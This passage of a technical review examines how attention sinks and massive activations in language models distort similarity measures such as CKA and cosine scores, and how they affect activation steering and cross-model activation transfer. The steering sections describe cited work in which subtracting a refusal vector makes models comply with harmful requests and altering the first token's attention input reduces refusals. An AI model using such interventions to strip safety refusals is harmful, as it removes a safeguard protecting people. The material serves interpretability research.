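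| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

Raising the maximum from 256 to 4,096 hardly changes the sink rate, but leaving out the early positions lowers it to between 1% and 13%. They conclude that sinks mainly help a model predict from short contexts. They also observe that sink heads mostly attend to nearby tokens, and suggest that the first token absorbs attention that would otherwise go to distant ones. This is almost the reverse of the over-mixing theory, in which long contexts create the need for a sink.

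The first three rows of the table address the same question as the experiment by Barbero and colleagues, and the results may be compatible. The shortest context in the table is 256 tokens, twice the length at which the small models had almost no sink. The 7-billion-parameter model also trained on 20 times as much text. If short contexts delay the sink without preventing it, their effect could be large after 5 billion tokens and nearly gone after 100 billion. Training the small models for much longer would test this.

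The last four rows come from models trained with the early positions removed from the loss, whereas Barbero and colleagues changed the length of the training texts. Sun, Canziani and colleagues calculated every sink rate on texts of 64 tokens, so for these four models, all 64 positions were excluded from the loss during training. The low rates show that few heads have a sink there, but they don't show what the heads do after position 1,024 or 2,048, where the models learned to predict.

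There are two reasons to suspect that sinks survive in longer texts. First, the largest activation in three of the four models is 8 to 11 times the baseline, whereas gates that removed sinks also made massive activations much smaller. Second, the sink may have moved past the end of the 64-token test. When Gu and colleagues left the first five tokens out of the loss, the sink could form at any of those five. Leaving out the first thousand positions might likewise let a sink form at any of a thousand tokens, most of which a 64-token test would not reach. The comparison is loose, because Gu and colleagues also changed the attention mask.

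Testing the same models on texts of several thousand tokens, and counting every position as a possible sink, would resolve the question. If sinks were common there, the short test texts would explain the apparent collapse. If sinks were still rare, the result would be strong evidence against the over-mixing theory, because the theory predicts the strongest sinks in long contexts.

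## What sinks do to measures of representation similarity

Researchers compare vectors from the residual stream to measure how similarly two models represent text, or how similarly one model represents two texts. Most of these measures multiply vectors or square their lengths, so the very long vector at an attention sink can determine the result. One widely used score can come close to 1 when both models have a sink, even if they represent the text differently, and close to 0 when only one has a sink, even if they represent every other token identically.

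### A layer that looks one-dimensional

Take one text of 64 tokens and write their vectors at some layer as the rows of a matrix $X$. Its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ measure how far the rows extend in a set of perpendicular directions, and their squares add up to the total squared length of all rows. The largest square, $\sigma_1^2$, is the most that any single direction can account for. The first token's own direction accounts for at least that token's whole squared length. If the first token's vector is 100 times as long as each of the other 63, then

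$$\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2} \;\ge\; \frac{100^2}{100^2 + 63} \approx 99.4\%$$

whatever the other tokens are. Judged by its singular values alone, the layer uses little more than one dimension.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* proves a slightly stronger version. If $\theta_i$ is the angle between token $i$ and the first token, then

$$\sigma_1^2 \;\ge\; \lVert x_1 \rVert^2 + \sum_{i \ge 2} \lVert x_i \rVert^2 \cos^2\theta_i$$

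The sum also includes the part of the other tokens that lies along the first token's direction. In the paper's measurements, this part is small in the middle layers, so the massive activation accounts for nearly all of the sum.

A common summary of the singular values is their entropy, $H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$, where $p_j$ is the share of $\sigma_j^2$ in the total. If 64 tokens extend equally in 64 directions, the entropy is 6 bits. In the example it is at most 0.09 bits, even if the other 63 tokens are all perpendicular to one another, which is as spread out as they can be. Without the first token, the entropy of those 63 tokens would be 5.98 bits. The entropy can therefore be very low even when the rest of the text isn't compressed at all.

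### Compression valleys

In many language models, the entropy of the token representations falls sharply in the middle layers and recovers towards the end. Skean and colleagues described this compression valley in 2025 and suggested that models discard irrelevant information there. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* attributes the valley to massive activations instead.

The paper tracks the entropy, the sink rate and the length of the BOS vector through six models with between 410 million and about 8 billion parameters, using 7,500 school-level maths problems. The results look similar on code, web text and harder maths. It also covers three models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, but on only one problem. One of these, GPT-OSS 120B, has built-in sinks but still has massive activations and the valley.

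For each model, the paper correlates layer-to-layer changes in the length of the BOS vector with changes in entropy and in the sink rate. The correlation with entropy averages −0.9 across models (standard deviation 0.18), and the correlation with the sink rate one layer later averages 0.58 (standard deviation 0.25). Llama 3 8B is an outlier because its BOS vector is very long in almost every layer, which leaves few changes to correlate.

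The first correlation is almost mathematically guaranteed, because the BOS vector is one of the rows used to calculate the entropy. The second correlation is more informative. It is clearly weaker, as we'd expect if sinks can also form before massive activations or without them.

In a further test on Llama 3 8B, the researchers removed the massive activation by deleting only what the first feed-forward block adds to the BOS vector. The BOS vector then stayed within twice the length of the others, the sink rate fell from between 85% and 100% to zero, and the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. The paper gives these entropy values in bits, but they are probably fractions of the maximum, because half a bit would still be strong compression and the paper's main graph shows normalised entropy.

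Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up the massive activation in several layers, and the valley disappeared only when the researchers intervened in all of those layers. The paper also mentions models in which the sink remained after the compression was gone, so the massive activation explains the valley more reliably than it explains the sink.

The paper then argues that compression is useful, because simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors do best at 25% to 75% of its depth, roughly where the valley lies. The usefulness of compression doesn't follow from the theorem, which puts no limit on how the ordinary tokens spread out. Recomputing the entropy without the first token would show whether the ordinary tokens are compressed too. The test in Llama 3 8B suggests that much of the valley would disappear, though deleting the massive activation also changes what later layers compute.

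### The cosine between averaged sentences

Many studies represent a sentence by the average of its token vectors and compare two sentences by the cosine between their averages. A shared sink vector pushes this cosine towards 1. Once the massive activation has formed, the first token's vector is nearly the same in every text, as Shi and colleagues found in Qwen3-4B, so we can treat it as a constant vector $s$ in every average.

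Suppose that two sentences have $T$ tokens each, that $s$ is $r$ times as long as any other token's vector, and that all the other vectors are perpendicular to $s$ and to one another. The sentences then have nothing in common apart from the sink, and the cosine between their averages is

$$\frac{r^2}{r^2 + T - 1}$$

With eight tokens and a ratio of 100, the cosine between the two unrelated sentences is 0.9993. Identical sentences would score 1, so every pair scores between 0.9993 and 1. At a ratio of 10, the unrelated sentences still score 0.93. Longer texts lower the cosine only slowly. With 64 tokens and a ratio of 100, it is 0.994.

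In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) encountered this problem while preparing to transfer activations between models. When he averaged over all tokens, the cosine similarity was about 1.000 for essentially any pair of words, even a random one. He traced this to a single early token and excluded position zero from all later averages for the models with a causal mask. AI agents ran and analysed the experiments in this single-author preprint, which reports the finding only as an observation from debugging. But the result matches the formula's prediction for short inputs, and anyone with an open-weight model can check it in minutes.

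Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) described a related distortion in *All Bark and No Bite*, before the term "massive activations" was in use. They studied why two random tokens often have a high cosine in transformer language models. They split the cosine into one term per coordinate, $u_i v_i / (\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert)$, and found that a few "rogue dimensions" supplied most of it. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99, but without the first coordinate it is zero. Earlier work had treated the high cosines as a property of the whole space, as if all vectors pointed into a narrow cone. Rogue dimensions are large in tokens generally, so removing the sink token doesn't remove them.

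### CKA over tokens

Cosines only work within one model, because the coordinates of two models don't correspond. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) gets around this by comparing how each model arranges the same inputs. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' vectors for the same $n$ tokens, after subtracting the mean of every column. Linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

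where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The same score results from listing, for each model, the dot products between all pairs of tokens and taking the cosine between the two lists. Rotating or rescaling one model's vectors doesn't change it, and the models may have different widths.

Five tokens are enough to show what a sink does. Both models give the first token a long vector, and they divide the other four in unrelated ways:

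| Token | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| First | (0, $r$) | (0, $r$) |
| Second | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Third | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Fourth | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Fifth | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |

Without the first token, CKA is exactly zero. With it, the formula gives

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{r^4}{r^4 + n^2}$$

where $n$ is 5. At $r=5$, the score is already 0.96, and at $r=10$ it is 0.998. Centring doesn't help. It moves the first token a little towards the others and leaves a pattern in which one token stands on one side and all the rest on the other. Both models have this pattern, whatever direction their sink vectors take.

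The formula also holds for longer texts divided in the same balanced way. The score passes 0.5 when the first token's relative length exceeds the square root of the number of tokens, which is about 8 for 65 tokens and 64 for 4,097. Adding more texts of the same length doesn't weaken the sink's effect, because each text has its own sink. If the ordinary tokens spread over many directions instead of one, their dot products are smaller overall, and the sink dominates the score at a smaller relative length.

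The opposite error occurs when only one model has a sink. The following scores are for 65 tokens. In the last column, the second model's first token has the same length as its other tokens:

| Relative length of the first token | Both models have the sink, other tokens unrelated | One model has the sink, other tokens identical |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
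| 30 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

A comparison between an ordinary model and one with gated attention could fall into the last column, because gates make massive activations much smaller. The two models could look unrelated even if both treated any given word the same way.

All of these scores are derived from idealised vectors, not measured in language models. Two results from other settings support them. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) finds that the largest singular values dominate CKA, which makes it insensitive to meaningful differences in the smaller ones. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, tested the one-sided case directly. They compared a set of vectors with a copy in which 2% of the points had been moved, and CKA fell almost to zero as they moved those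 points further away. This happened with 1,000 random vectors and with 10,000 vectors from an image model.

The risk that massive activations distort a similarity score depends on where in the model a study takes its vectors. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) stacks the vectors of non-padding tokens from all its texts and computes CKA between 11 sites in every layer. The risk is small at the normalised inputs, where no token's vector can be extremely long. It is greatest at the output of the feed-forward block that writes the massive activation, where a single token's vector could determine the score. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) also compares attention and feed-forward outputs across token positions, between models trained from different random seeds. If those models have massive activations, these could account for part of the measured similarity.

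### CKA over sentences

Researchers often compute CKA on one averaged vector per text instead of one per token. This might seem safe, since the sink adds nearly the same vector to every average and centring removes constants. It is safe if all texts have the same number of tokens. If text $i$ has $T_i$ tokens, however, the sink contributes $s/T_i$, and centring leaves

$$s\left(\frac{1}{T_i} - \overline{\left(\frac{1}{T}\right)}\right)$$

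where the bar marks the average over all texts. What remains depends only on the text's length.

Suppose two sentences have 10 tokens and two have 20. Each sentence has a sink vector of length 100, and its other token vectors have length 1. Averaging the token vectors gives a sink contribution of length 10 in the short sentences and 5 in the long ones, so after centring they sit 2.5 units on either side of the mean. The other nine tokens in a short sentence, if their vectors are unrelated, together contribute a vector of length only 0.3. If two models arrange this content in unrelated ways, CKA should be zero, but the sink raises it to 0.9998. Even with lengths of 10 and 11 tokens, CKA is 0.84.

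These figures are also derived, and they assume that both models split the sentences into the same number of tokens. Different tokenisers give different counts, but a sentence that is long for one model is usually long for another, so much of the effect should remain. A study could therefore report that two models represent meaning similarly when the measured similarity comes mainly from sentence length.

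### Remedies and what they discard

The simplest remedy is to drop position zero before averaging or stacking the vectors. This loses little information because the sink's vector is nearly the same in every text. In a model without BOS, it also removes the first word's vector, but that vector retains little information about the word once the massive activation has formed.

Dropping only one position misses sinks elsewhere. LLaMA2-7B also has massive activations at the first full stop, so a researcher who represents each sentence by its last token may pick a sink every time. It is more thorough to look for tokens whose vectors resemble the first token's, as Wong and colleagues did to count secondary sinks. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) supports this approach. In a speech recognition model built on Llama, sinks in the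 middle of the input pointed in the direction of the BOS vector. Rotating them towards an ordinary token removed both the sink and the massive activation, and rotating an ordinary token towards BOS created both.

Even without position zero, scores can behave strangely. Cárdenas Piepereit compared Qwen2-0.5B with FLAN-T5, a Google model whose encoder has no causal mask, and repeated the comparison with untrained versions of both. Procrustes, the second measure below, rotates one set of vectors to fit the other as closely as possible. The third counts shared nearest neighbours. The scores are for the middle layers:

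| Measure | Untrained models | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.81–0.82 | 0.013–0.015 |
| Procrustes | 0.95 | 0.11–0.12 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | 0.05–0.06 | 0.18–0.30 |

By the first two measures, training makes the models less alike. He attributes this to a few coordinates with very large values in the trained models. That may explain the low trained scores, since extreme values in only one model push CKA towards zero. The high untrained scores probably have another cause. The study's concept pairs contain at most 48 words, far fewer than the 896 and 768 coordinates in the models' vectors. If CKA used only these words, even random vectors would score about 0.94. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows this inflation on random matrices, and that a debiased version of CKA removes it. Debiasing doesn't remove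 a sink, though, because the sink is a real pattern that both models share.

Clipping reduces large coordinates wherever they occur. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2026) clips every value at the 95th percentile of absolute values, scales each vector to length one and then computes debiased CKA. If the sink's coordinates exceed the limit in every text, clipping makes them almost constant, and centring can remove them. Clipping also discards the exact size of about 5% of all values, whether or not they are related to a sink.

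Wang and colleagues compared Qwen3-14B's vectors for 1,024 image captions with an image model's vectors for the pictures. The similarity score was 0.184 when they averaged Qwen's vectors over the prompt and 0.410 when they averaged over the text it then generated. Only the prompt contains the first token, so a sink there could lower the prompt's score, but after clipping this is unlikely to explain much of the gap. Single tokens near the end of the prompt leave out the first token, and they scored no better than the prompt average.

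Another option is to scale every token's vector to the same length before averaging or stacking, so that the first token counts no more than any other. In the CKA formula, $r$ becomes 1, and the score for unrelated content in 65 tokens falls to 0.0002. The scaling has to come before the averaging, because scaling the averaged sentence vectors doesn't change their cosine similarity, which ignores length.

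Scaling every token's vector to the same length discards any information in the lengths of ordinary tokens and doesn't remove the sink's direction. In *OrthoRank*, Shin, Oh and Oh (2025) examined normalised vectors in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. After the layer where the sink forms, its direction hardly changed, while the other tokens gradually turned towards it. Cosine similarities between all tokens can therefore rise in later layers for reasons unrelated to the particular text. Centring removes the part of this drift that all tokens share.

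Rank-based scores ignore how far away an outlier is. Soares and colleagues propose the Triplet Similarity Index, the share of triplets for which both models agree on whether token A is closer to B or to C. Unrelated representations score about 0.5. One outlier among $n$ tokens can affect only the triplets that contain it, which make up $3/n$ of the total. A single sink in 64 tokens can therefore change the score by at most 4.7 percentage points. In an eight-token text the limit is 37.5 points, so a sink can still distort the score on very short inputs.

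Nearest-neighbour scores also use ranks, but they depend on how a study defines closeness. In the test with 2% outliers, mutual nearest neighbours fell almost to zero as well. Soares and colleagues attribute this to measuring closeness by the dot product, which makes a very long vector the nearest neighbour of many others. Neighbour scores also lose information that CKA keeps. For example, a whole group of texts can move to a distant part of the space without changing any text's neighbours.

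Using ranks doesn't remove the sink's effect from averages that already include it. In the example with sentences of 10 and 11 tokens, the sink alone puts two sentences of different length at least 0.91 apart, while two of equal length are at most 0.6 apart. Each sentence's nearest neighbour therefore has the same length in both models. The sink has to be removed before averaging, whichever similarity score is used.

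### Whether sinks could create a false trend with model size

Any distortion from sinks matters most for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of the world, even across text and images. If sinks inflate similarity more in larger models, some of the measured convergence could be an artefact.

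Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that greater width and depth also inflate similarity scores. For a fixed number of samples, CKA between unrelated random vectors rises with their width, the number of coordinates. With 1,024 samples, it is about 0.5 for vectors of 1,024 coordinates and 0.8 for vectors of 4,096. Depth inflates scores because studies often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, so more layers mean more chances of a high score by luck.

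Their correction shuffles one model's samples many times, so that its vectors no longer match the other model's inputs. A score counts as similarity only if it is higher than nearly all the scores from shuffled samples. To correct for depth, they take the highest score over all pairs of layers after each shuffle, just as in the real comparison. After this calibration, the trend in CKA and other global measures largely disappeared, but the agreement on nearest neighbours remained. They conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

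The CKA trend may never have been strong. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that Huh and colleagues found a clear trend only in nearest-neighbour overlap, and a very weak one in CKA. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that two models can agree on the order of all distances and still have a low CKA if one stretches long distances more than the other. A gap between CKA and neighbour scores therefore does not prove that a sink or any other outlier caused it.

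Calibrating a similarity score against shuffled data would still count a shared sink as genuine similarity. Shuffling one model's tokens moves its sink out of line with the other model's, so the shuffled scores are low and the real score looks high by comparison. When vectors are averaged over each sentence, shuffling has the same effect because it breaks the match between sentence lengths.

One way this could produce a trend with model size is if larger models had larger massive activations. In 65-token texts, CKA is already 0.99 at a relative length of 30, so further growth can't raise it noticeably. In texts of about 4,100 tokens, increasing the relative length from 30 to 100 would raise CKA from 0.05 to 0.86. But in released models such as the LLaMA2 family, massive activations don't grow steadily with size.

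Model size more plausibly affects similarity scores through depth. If the sink's long vector is missing only from the first two and last two layers, it affects 8 of 12 layers in a small model and 76 of 80 in a large one. A study that averages CKA over corresponding layers would then find more similarity between deep models than between shallow ones, even if the models differed in no other way. Taking the highest score over all layers would hide this difference, because one affected pair of layers is enough to reach the maximum.

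Both routes require sinks in both models, so they can't easily explain a rise in similarity between language and image models, which is central to the hypothesis. An image model's vectors don't depend on how many tokens a caption has, so the length term in the language model would lower the score, and a stronger sink would lower it further. In comparisons between language models, sinks can also affect the neighbour scores if the averages include the first token. Computing the same scores with and without sink tokens at every model size would show how much of any trend sinks cause.

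## What sinks do to steering

Steering changes a model's behaviour while it runs, without retraining it. Researchers add a fixed vector to the residual stream, for example one that makes the model more likely to refuse a request. If $h_t$ is the vector of token $t$ at the chosen layer, the steered vector is

$$h_t' = h_t + \beta v$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and $\beta$ sets its strength. A sink can distort the direction of $v$ when researchers extract it, mislead them about the right strength, and make the first token respond differently from the rest. The first two problems are easy to avoid. The third is harder to assess, because there seems to be no published experiment that tests it directly.

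### Extracting the vector

Researchers make most steering vectors by running the model on two sets of texts, such as harmful and harmless requests, and subtracting the average vector of one set from that of the other. If they average each text over all its tokens, the sink contributes $s/T$ to the average for a text of $T$ tokens, where $s$ is the sink's vector. The subtraction removes the sink's contribution only if $1/T$ has the same average in both sets.

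Suppose the sink has a norm (vector length) of 1,000 and every other token a norm of 10. If the texts in one set have 10 tokens and those in the other have 20, the subtraction leaves a sink component with a norm of 50. The ordinary tokens can contribute at most 18.5, so the vector would mainly encode text length. Even texts of 20 and 21 tokens leave a sink component with a norm of 2.4. Such differences in token count arise easily when one set contains an extra instruction.

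Some steering methods use the first principal component of the differences in activations between paired texts, which is the direction in which those differences vary most. If the difference in length varies from pair to pair, that direction could be the sink's direction, even when the two sets of texts have the same average length.

Reading only the last token avoids the sink at position zero, but in Llama 2 7B that token can still have a massive activation if it is the first full stop. *House of Cards* (2024) shows that in Llama 2 13B, only the first token has a massive activation. A rule for excluding tokens that works for one model can therefore fail for a different size in the same family.

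The sink's effect on the average also depends on whether the texts begin with BOS. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Gemma 7B and the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 have no massive activations without BOS. Leaving it out would keep the sink out of the average, but these models predict text less well without it.

Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, tested which tokens give the best steering vectors. They used Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, all trained to follow instructions, and tried to make them mention a concept, adopt a style, refuse or talk nonsense. The source text was either a prompt that asked for the behaviour, an answer that showed it, or both. A language model judged whether each steered output showed the behaviour and was still readable. The table gives the average success rate, using the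 best layers and strength for each condition:

| Source text | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Prompt and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

A sink could be part of why averaging does worse on prompts alone, since the averages include the first token. If it were the whole reason, averaging should also do worse on prompts with answers, but there it comes out 18 points ahead. Adding the answers makes the text longer, which dilutes the sink, so the table doesn't rule out some harm. Recomputing the averages without the first token would show how much harm the sink does.

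Ye and colleagues have a different explanation, arguing that the best vectors come from the point just before the model produces the behaviour. That point is the last token if the text is only a prompt, but it is somewhere in the middle if the text also includes an answer. When they removed the direction found there from the averaged prompt-and-answer vectors, success fell by 8 to 22 percentage points.

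Subtracting the vector for the same question without the instruction also improved the last-token vectors. In Gemma, for vectors averaged across examples, success rose from 60% with an ordinary contrast between positive and negative examples to 86% with this subtraction. Both methods use only the last token, so the gain doesn't come from removing a sink at position zero.

### Choosing the strength

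A sink can also make the steering strength $\beta$ too high if researchers set it in proportion to the mean length of the tokens' vectors. If 63 tokens have vectors of length 10 and the sink has one of length 1,000, the mean is about 25 and the median is 10. A strength based on the mean is then 2.5 times too high, and a steering vector meant to turn an ordinary token's vector by 45 degrees would turn it by 69.

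The error depends on the length of the text, and it is larger still for the root mean square (RMS):

| Tokens in the text | Median length | Mean length | RMS length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 | 72 | 250 |
| 64 | 10 | 25 | 125 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 11 | 33 |

The mean jumps at the layer where the massive activation forms, so a researcher who compares layers could mistake the effect of a higher dose for a more responsive layer. The same problem can affect a comparison between two models if only one has a massive activation.

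A factor of 2.5 is large enough to matter. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) describes models fine-tuned to report when a vector had been added to their activations. Gemma 2 9B reported 56% of injections at a strength of 1 and 94% at a strength of 2. Too much steering also damages the text. At a strength of 32, the highest used in the paper, more than half of the responses from an ordinary Qwen2.5 32B were incoherent.

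Using the median length avoids the problem, as does leaving sink tokens out of the measurement. Searching over steering strengths, as Ye and colleagues did, also works because it doesn't depend on an estimate of typical length.

### Adding the vector to the first token

Suppose a steering vector of length 10 is perpendicular to the hidden state it is added to. It turns an ordinary token's hidden state of length 10 by 45 degrees, but a sink's hidden state of length 1,000 by only 0.6 degrees. RMSNorm discards length before each block, so later layers receive almost the same input from the sink as they would without steering.

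The learned scale in RMSNorm makes the change somewhat larger. In Llama 2 7B, this scale strongly reduces the sink's dominant coordinate. If the scale were ten times larger for the other coordinates, the sink's input to attention would turn by about 6 degrees, which is still much less than 45.

In early layers, before the massive activation forms, the first token's vector usually has an ordinary length, and the same steering vector can turn it by 45 degrees. This can weaken the massive activation, because the output of the feed-forward block that creates it scales with the square of the cosine between the token's vector and a trigger direction. If that cosine is 0.5, adding a vector of equal length perpendicular to both lowers it to 0.35 and halves the block's output. A massive activation of 1,000 would shrink to about 500, which is still 50 times the length of an ordinary token's vector.

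A vector that points against the trigger direction could do much more. If it were half as long as the token's vector, it would lower the cosine from 0.5 to zero and stop the amplification. An early steering vector might therefore remove a sink or leave it almost intact, depending on the vector's direction.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues showed that the first attention block applies a fixed matrix to the first token. If steering starts before this block, the added vector also passes through that matrix. In a model that always begins with BOS, the steered first token has the same representation in every text because it attends only to itself.

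Gemma 7B is an exception. Its BOS vector is very long from the start, so even early steering should hardly turn it.

Researchers often steer in the middle layers, after the massive activation has formed. In Qwen3 8B it forms in layer 7, while the refusal vector described below is added at layer 20. At that depth, leaving position zero out of the steering should make little difference.

### How steering affects attention to the sink

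Steering can still change how much attention the sink receives, because it changes the queries of other tokens. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes single neurons that do this. When one becomes more active, a later head gives more attention to BOS and adds less to the residual stream. Other neurons have the opposite effect. The researchers measured this by deleting a neuron's contribution from one head's input and comparing the head's output before and after.

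A steering vector could work the same way. In a 64-token text, a sink whose attention score is 5.5 higher than every other token's receives 80% of the last token's attention. If steering cut that difference to 3.5, the sink's share would fall to 34% and the attention left for ordinary tokens would more than triple, so a head that had been nearly inactive would start to contribute.

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, tested whether refusal steering depends on changes like this. They steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B with the difference between the average vectors for harmful and harmless requests, read at one token after the instruction. They applied this difference vector at every position, including those in the prompt. Adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it should make it comply with harmful ones.

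They then blocked one route at a time. To freeze the attention weights, for example, they ran the model without steering before each new token, stored the weights and used them in the steered run. The losses are averages over the three models and both kinds of request:

| What they blocked | Loss of steering performance |
|---|---|
| All changes to attention weights | 8.8% |
| All changes to value vectors | 64.0% |
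| The vector's direct effect on values | 47.0% |
| The vector's direct effect on feed-forward blocks | 45.2% |

Freezing the attention weights also fixes how much attention every head gives to the sink. Refusal steering therefore works almost as well when attention to the sink cannot change, with a loss of at most 15% in any model and test. Attention to the sink may still change during normal steering, but most of the effect on refusal doesn't depend on that change.

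These results suggest another way for sinks to matter, which follows from how the vector enters the values. Cheng and colleagues show that steering adds a vector $u$ to a head's output that depends only on $v$ and the head's weights. For token $i$, it is multiplied by

$$\beta \sum_{j \le i} \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{\mathrm{rms}(h_j')}$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention to token $j$ and $\mathrm{rms}(h_j')$ is the root mean square of that token's steered vector. A sink contributes little to this sum because its vector is so long. If 80% of the attention goes to a sink 100 times as long as the other tokens, the sum is only 21% of what it would be if all the attention went to ordinary tokens.

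Sinks may weaken steering through the heads that use them, even if the steering vector leaves the attention weights unchanged. A model with stronger sinks might need a higher $\beta$. A nearly closed gate would also reduce a head's output, so replacing sinks with gates wouldn't necessarily make steering easier. No published work has tested either prediction.

Cheng and colleagues tested only refusal, at one layer in each model. Refusal may also be a special case, since a steering vector that changes which information a model retrieves from its prompt could depend more on queries and keys.

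### Interventions on the sink itself

Adding a vector of ordinary length does little to change a fully formed sink. In the example above, turning the sink by 45 degrees would take a vector of length 1,000. A rotation can turn the sink by any angle without changing its length.

*Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* used such a rotation to remove sinks from the middle of the input, replacing a sink's vector $h_i$ with

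$$h_i' = \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{h_f}{\lVert h_f \rVert}$$

where $h_f$ is the nearest ordinary token's vector.

The reverse rotation turned an ordinary token into a sink, so steering with a vector averaged over all tokens could in principle create new sinks throughout the text. If the vector contains a large sink component, adding it turns ordinary tokens towards the sink's direction. A vector made up entirely of that component and three times as long as an ordinary token's vector would give the token a cosine of 0.95 with the sink.

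The speech researchers also trained the model to keep other tokens' directions away from that of BOS, which removed the intermediate sinks that had appeared during fine-tuning. Errors fell most when the input was heavily compressed. In lip-reading, for instance, the word error rate fell from 45% to 34% at high compression but hardly changed without compression. These results apply to the intermediate sinks, not the one at BOS.

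Weakening the massive activation where it forms is a more direct test of its role. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* reports that when researchers reduced the activation's length, the entropy of the representations rose and sinks generally weakened, though the change in sinks was less predictable.

Shi and colleagues changed the first token's input to attention in a safety-trained Qwen3-4B, in the layer where the massive activation forms and in every later layer. Zeroing 70% of that input's coordinates raised the model's score on XSTest, which checks for needless refusals, from 66% to 74%. Results on a separate test with harmful requests changed little. Changing the first token's role in attention can therefore shift refusal behaviour without a refusal vector. This doesn't contradict the result of Cheng and colleagues, because a model may respond to a large change at the sink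 even if ordinary steering hardly uses the sink.

### Transferring activations between models

Cárdenas Piepereit tried to move an activation from one model into another. He trained a small network to translate the middle-layer vector for a question from a source model into the vector space of a target model. For 20 new questions, the translated vector was closest to the target model's own vector for the same question in 45% to 50% of cases, compared with 5% by chance.

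He then replaced one token's vector in the target model with the translated one and let the model write up to 25 tokens. A trial succeeded if the resulting text, represented by the target model, was closest to the original question. As a control, he inserted the vector for a different question. Each pair of models had 30 trials:

| Source and target | Correct question's vector | Wrong question's vector |
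|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B | 0.0% | 3.3% |

Only the first pair shows a significant effect ($p = 0.047$ after correction for three tests). The effect is based on seven successful trials, and the texts usually shared only a general theme with the question. For example, a question about the wheels on a bicycle led to text about how many legs animals have.

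A sink did affect an earlier version of the experiment. Cárdenas Piepereit first inserted the vector at position zero of a one-token prompt. He reports that this destroyed the attention mechanism for the rest of the text, so he moved the insertion to the last token of the prompt "Answer:". The failure fits what we know about sinks, because replacing the first token's vector removes the massive activation completely, while adding a vector of ordinary length barely changes its direction.

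Sinks are unlikely to explain the failures with Mistral in a simple way. The insertion no longer touches position zero, and he left that position out when he computed the vectors for causal models. A strong sink could still draw later tokens' attention away from the inserted vector, and Mistral-7B has a very high sink rate. But that would explain the difference between Mistral and Phi-3-mini only if Phi-3-mini had weaker sinks, which the experiment doesn't measure.

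The two target models also differ in size and instruction training, which Cárdenas Piepereit lists as possible causes, along with a poor choice of layer and 4-bit weights. Both targets used 4-bit weights, so those alone can't explain why only one failed. With just two target models, "architecture-dependent" describes the result but doesn't identify a cause. Measuring later tokens' attention to position zero and to the inserted vector would show whether sinks played a part.

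### Position zero and model size

The closest published test of position comes from Fonseca Rivera and Africa. They injected concept vectors at different places in Gemma 2 9B, at layer 28 of 42, after training it to report injections:

| Place of injection | Injections reported | Concept named correctly | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 88% | 71% | 6% |
| Middle token | 93% | 75% | 4% |
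| Last token | 84% | 68% | 5% |

If the first token was a sink, the vector should hardly have turned it, so 88% is surprisingly high. Perhaps the first token wasn't BOS, in which case Gemma 2 9B would have had no massive activation. The vector may also have been long. At a strength of 16, a vector of length 10 would turn the sink in the earlier example by 9 degrees. Finally, a model trained to detect injections may respond to changes too small to affect its ordinary behaviour. We therefore can't tell from this test whether steering works better with or without the first token.

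Comparing other steering studies can't settle this, because they differ in their models, vectors and tasks as well as in which tokens they steered. Cheng and colleagues steered every token, while Ye and colleagues steered only during generation, so they never changed the first token of the prompt.

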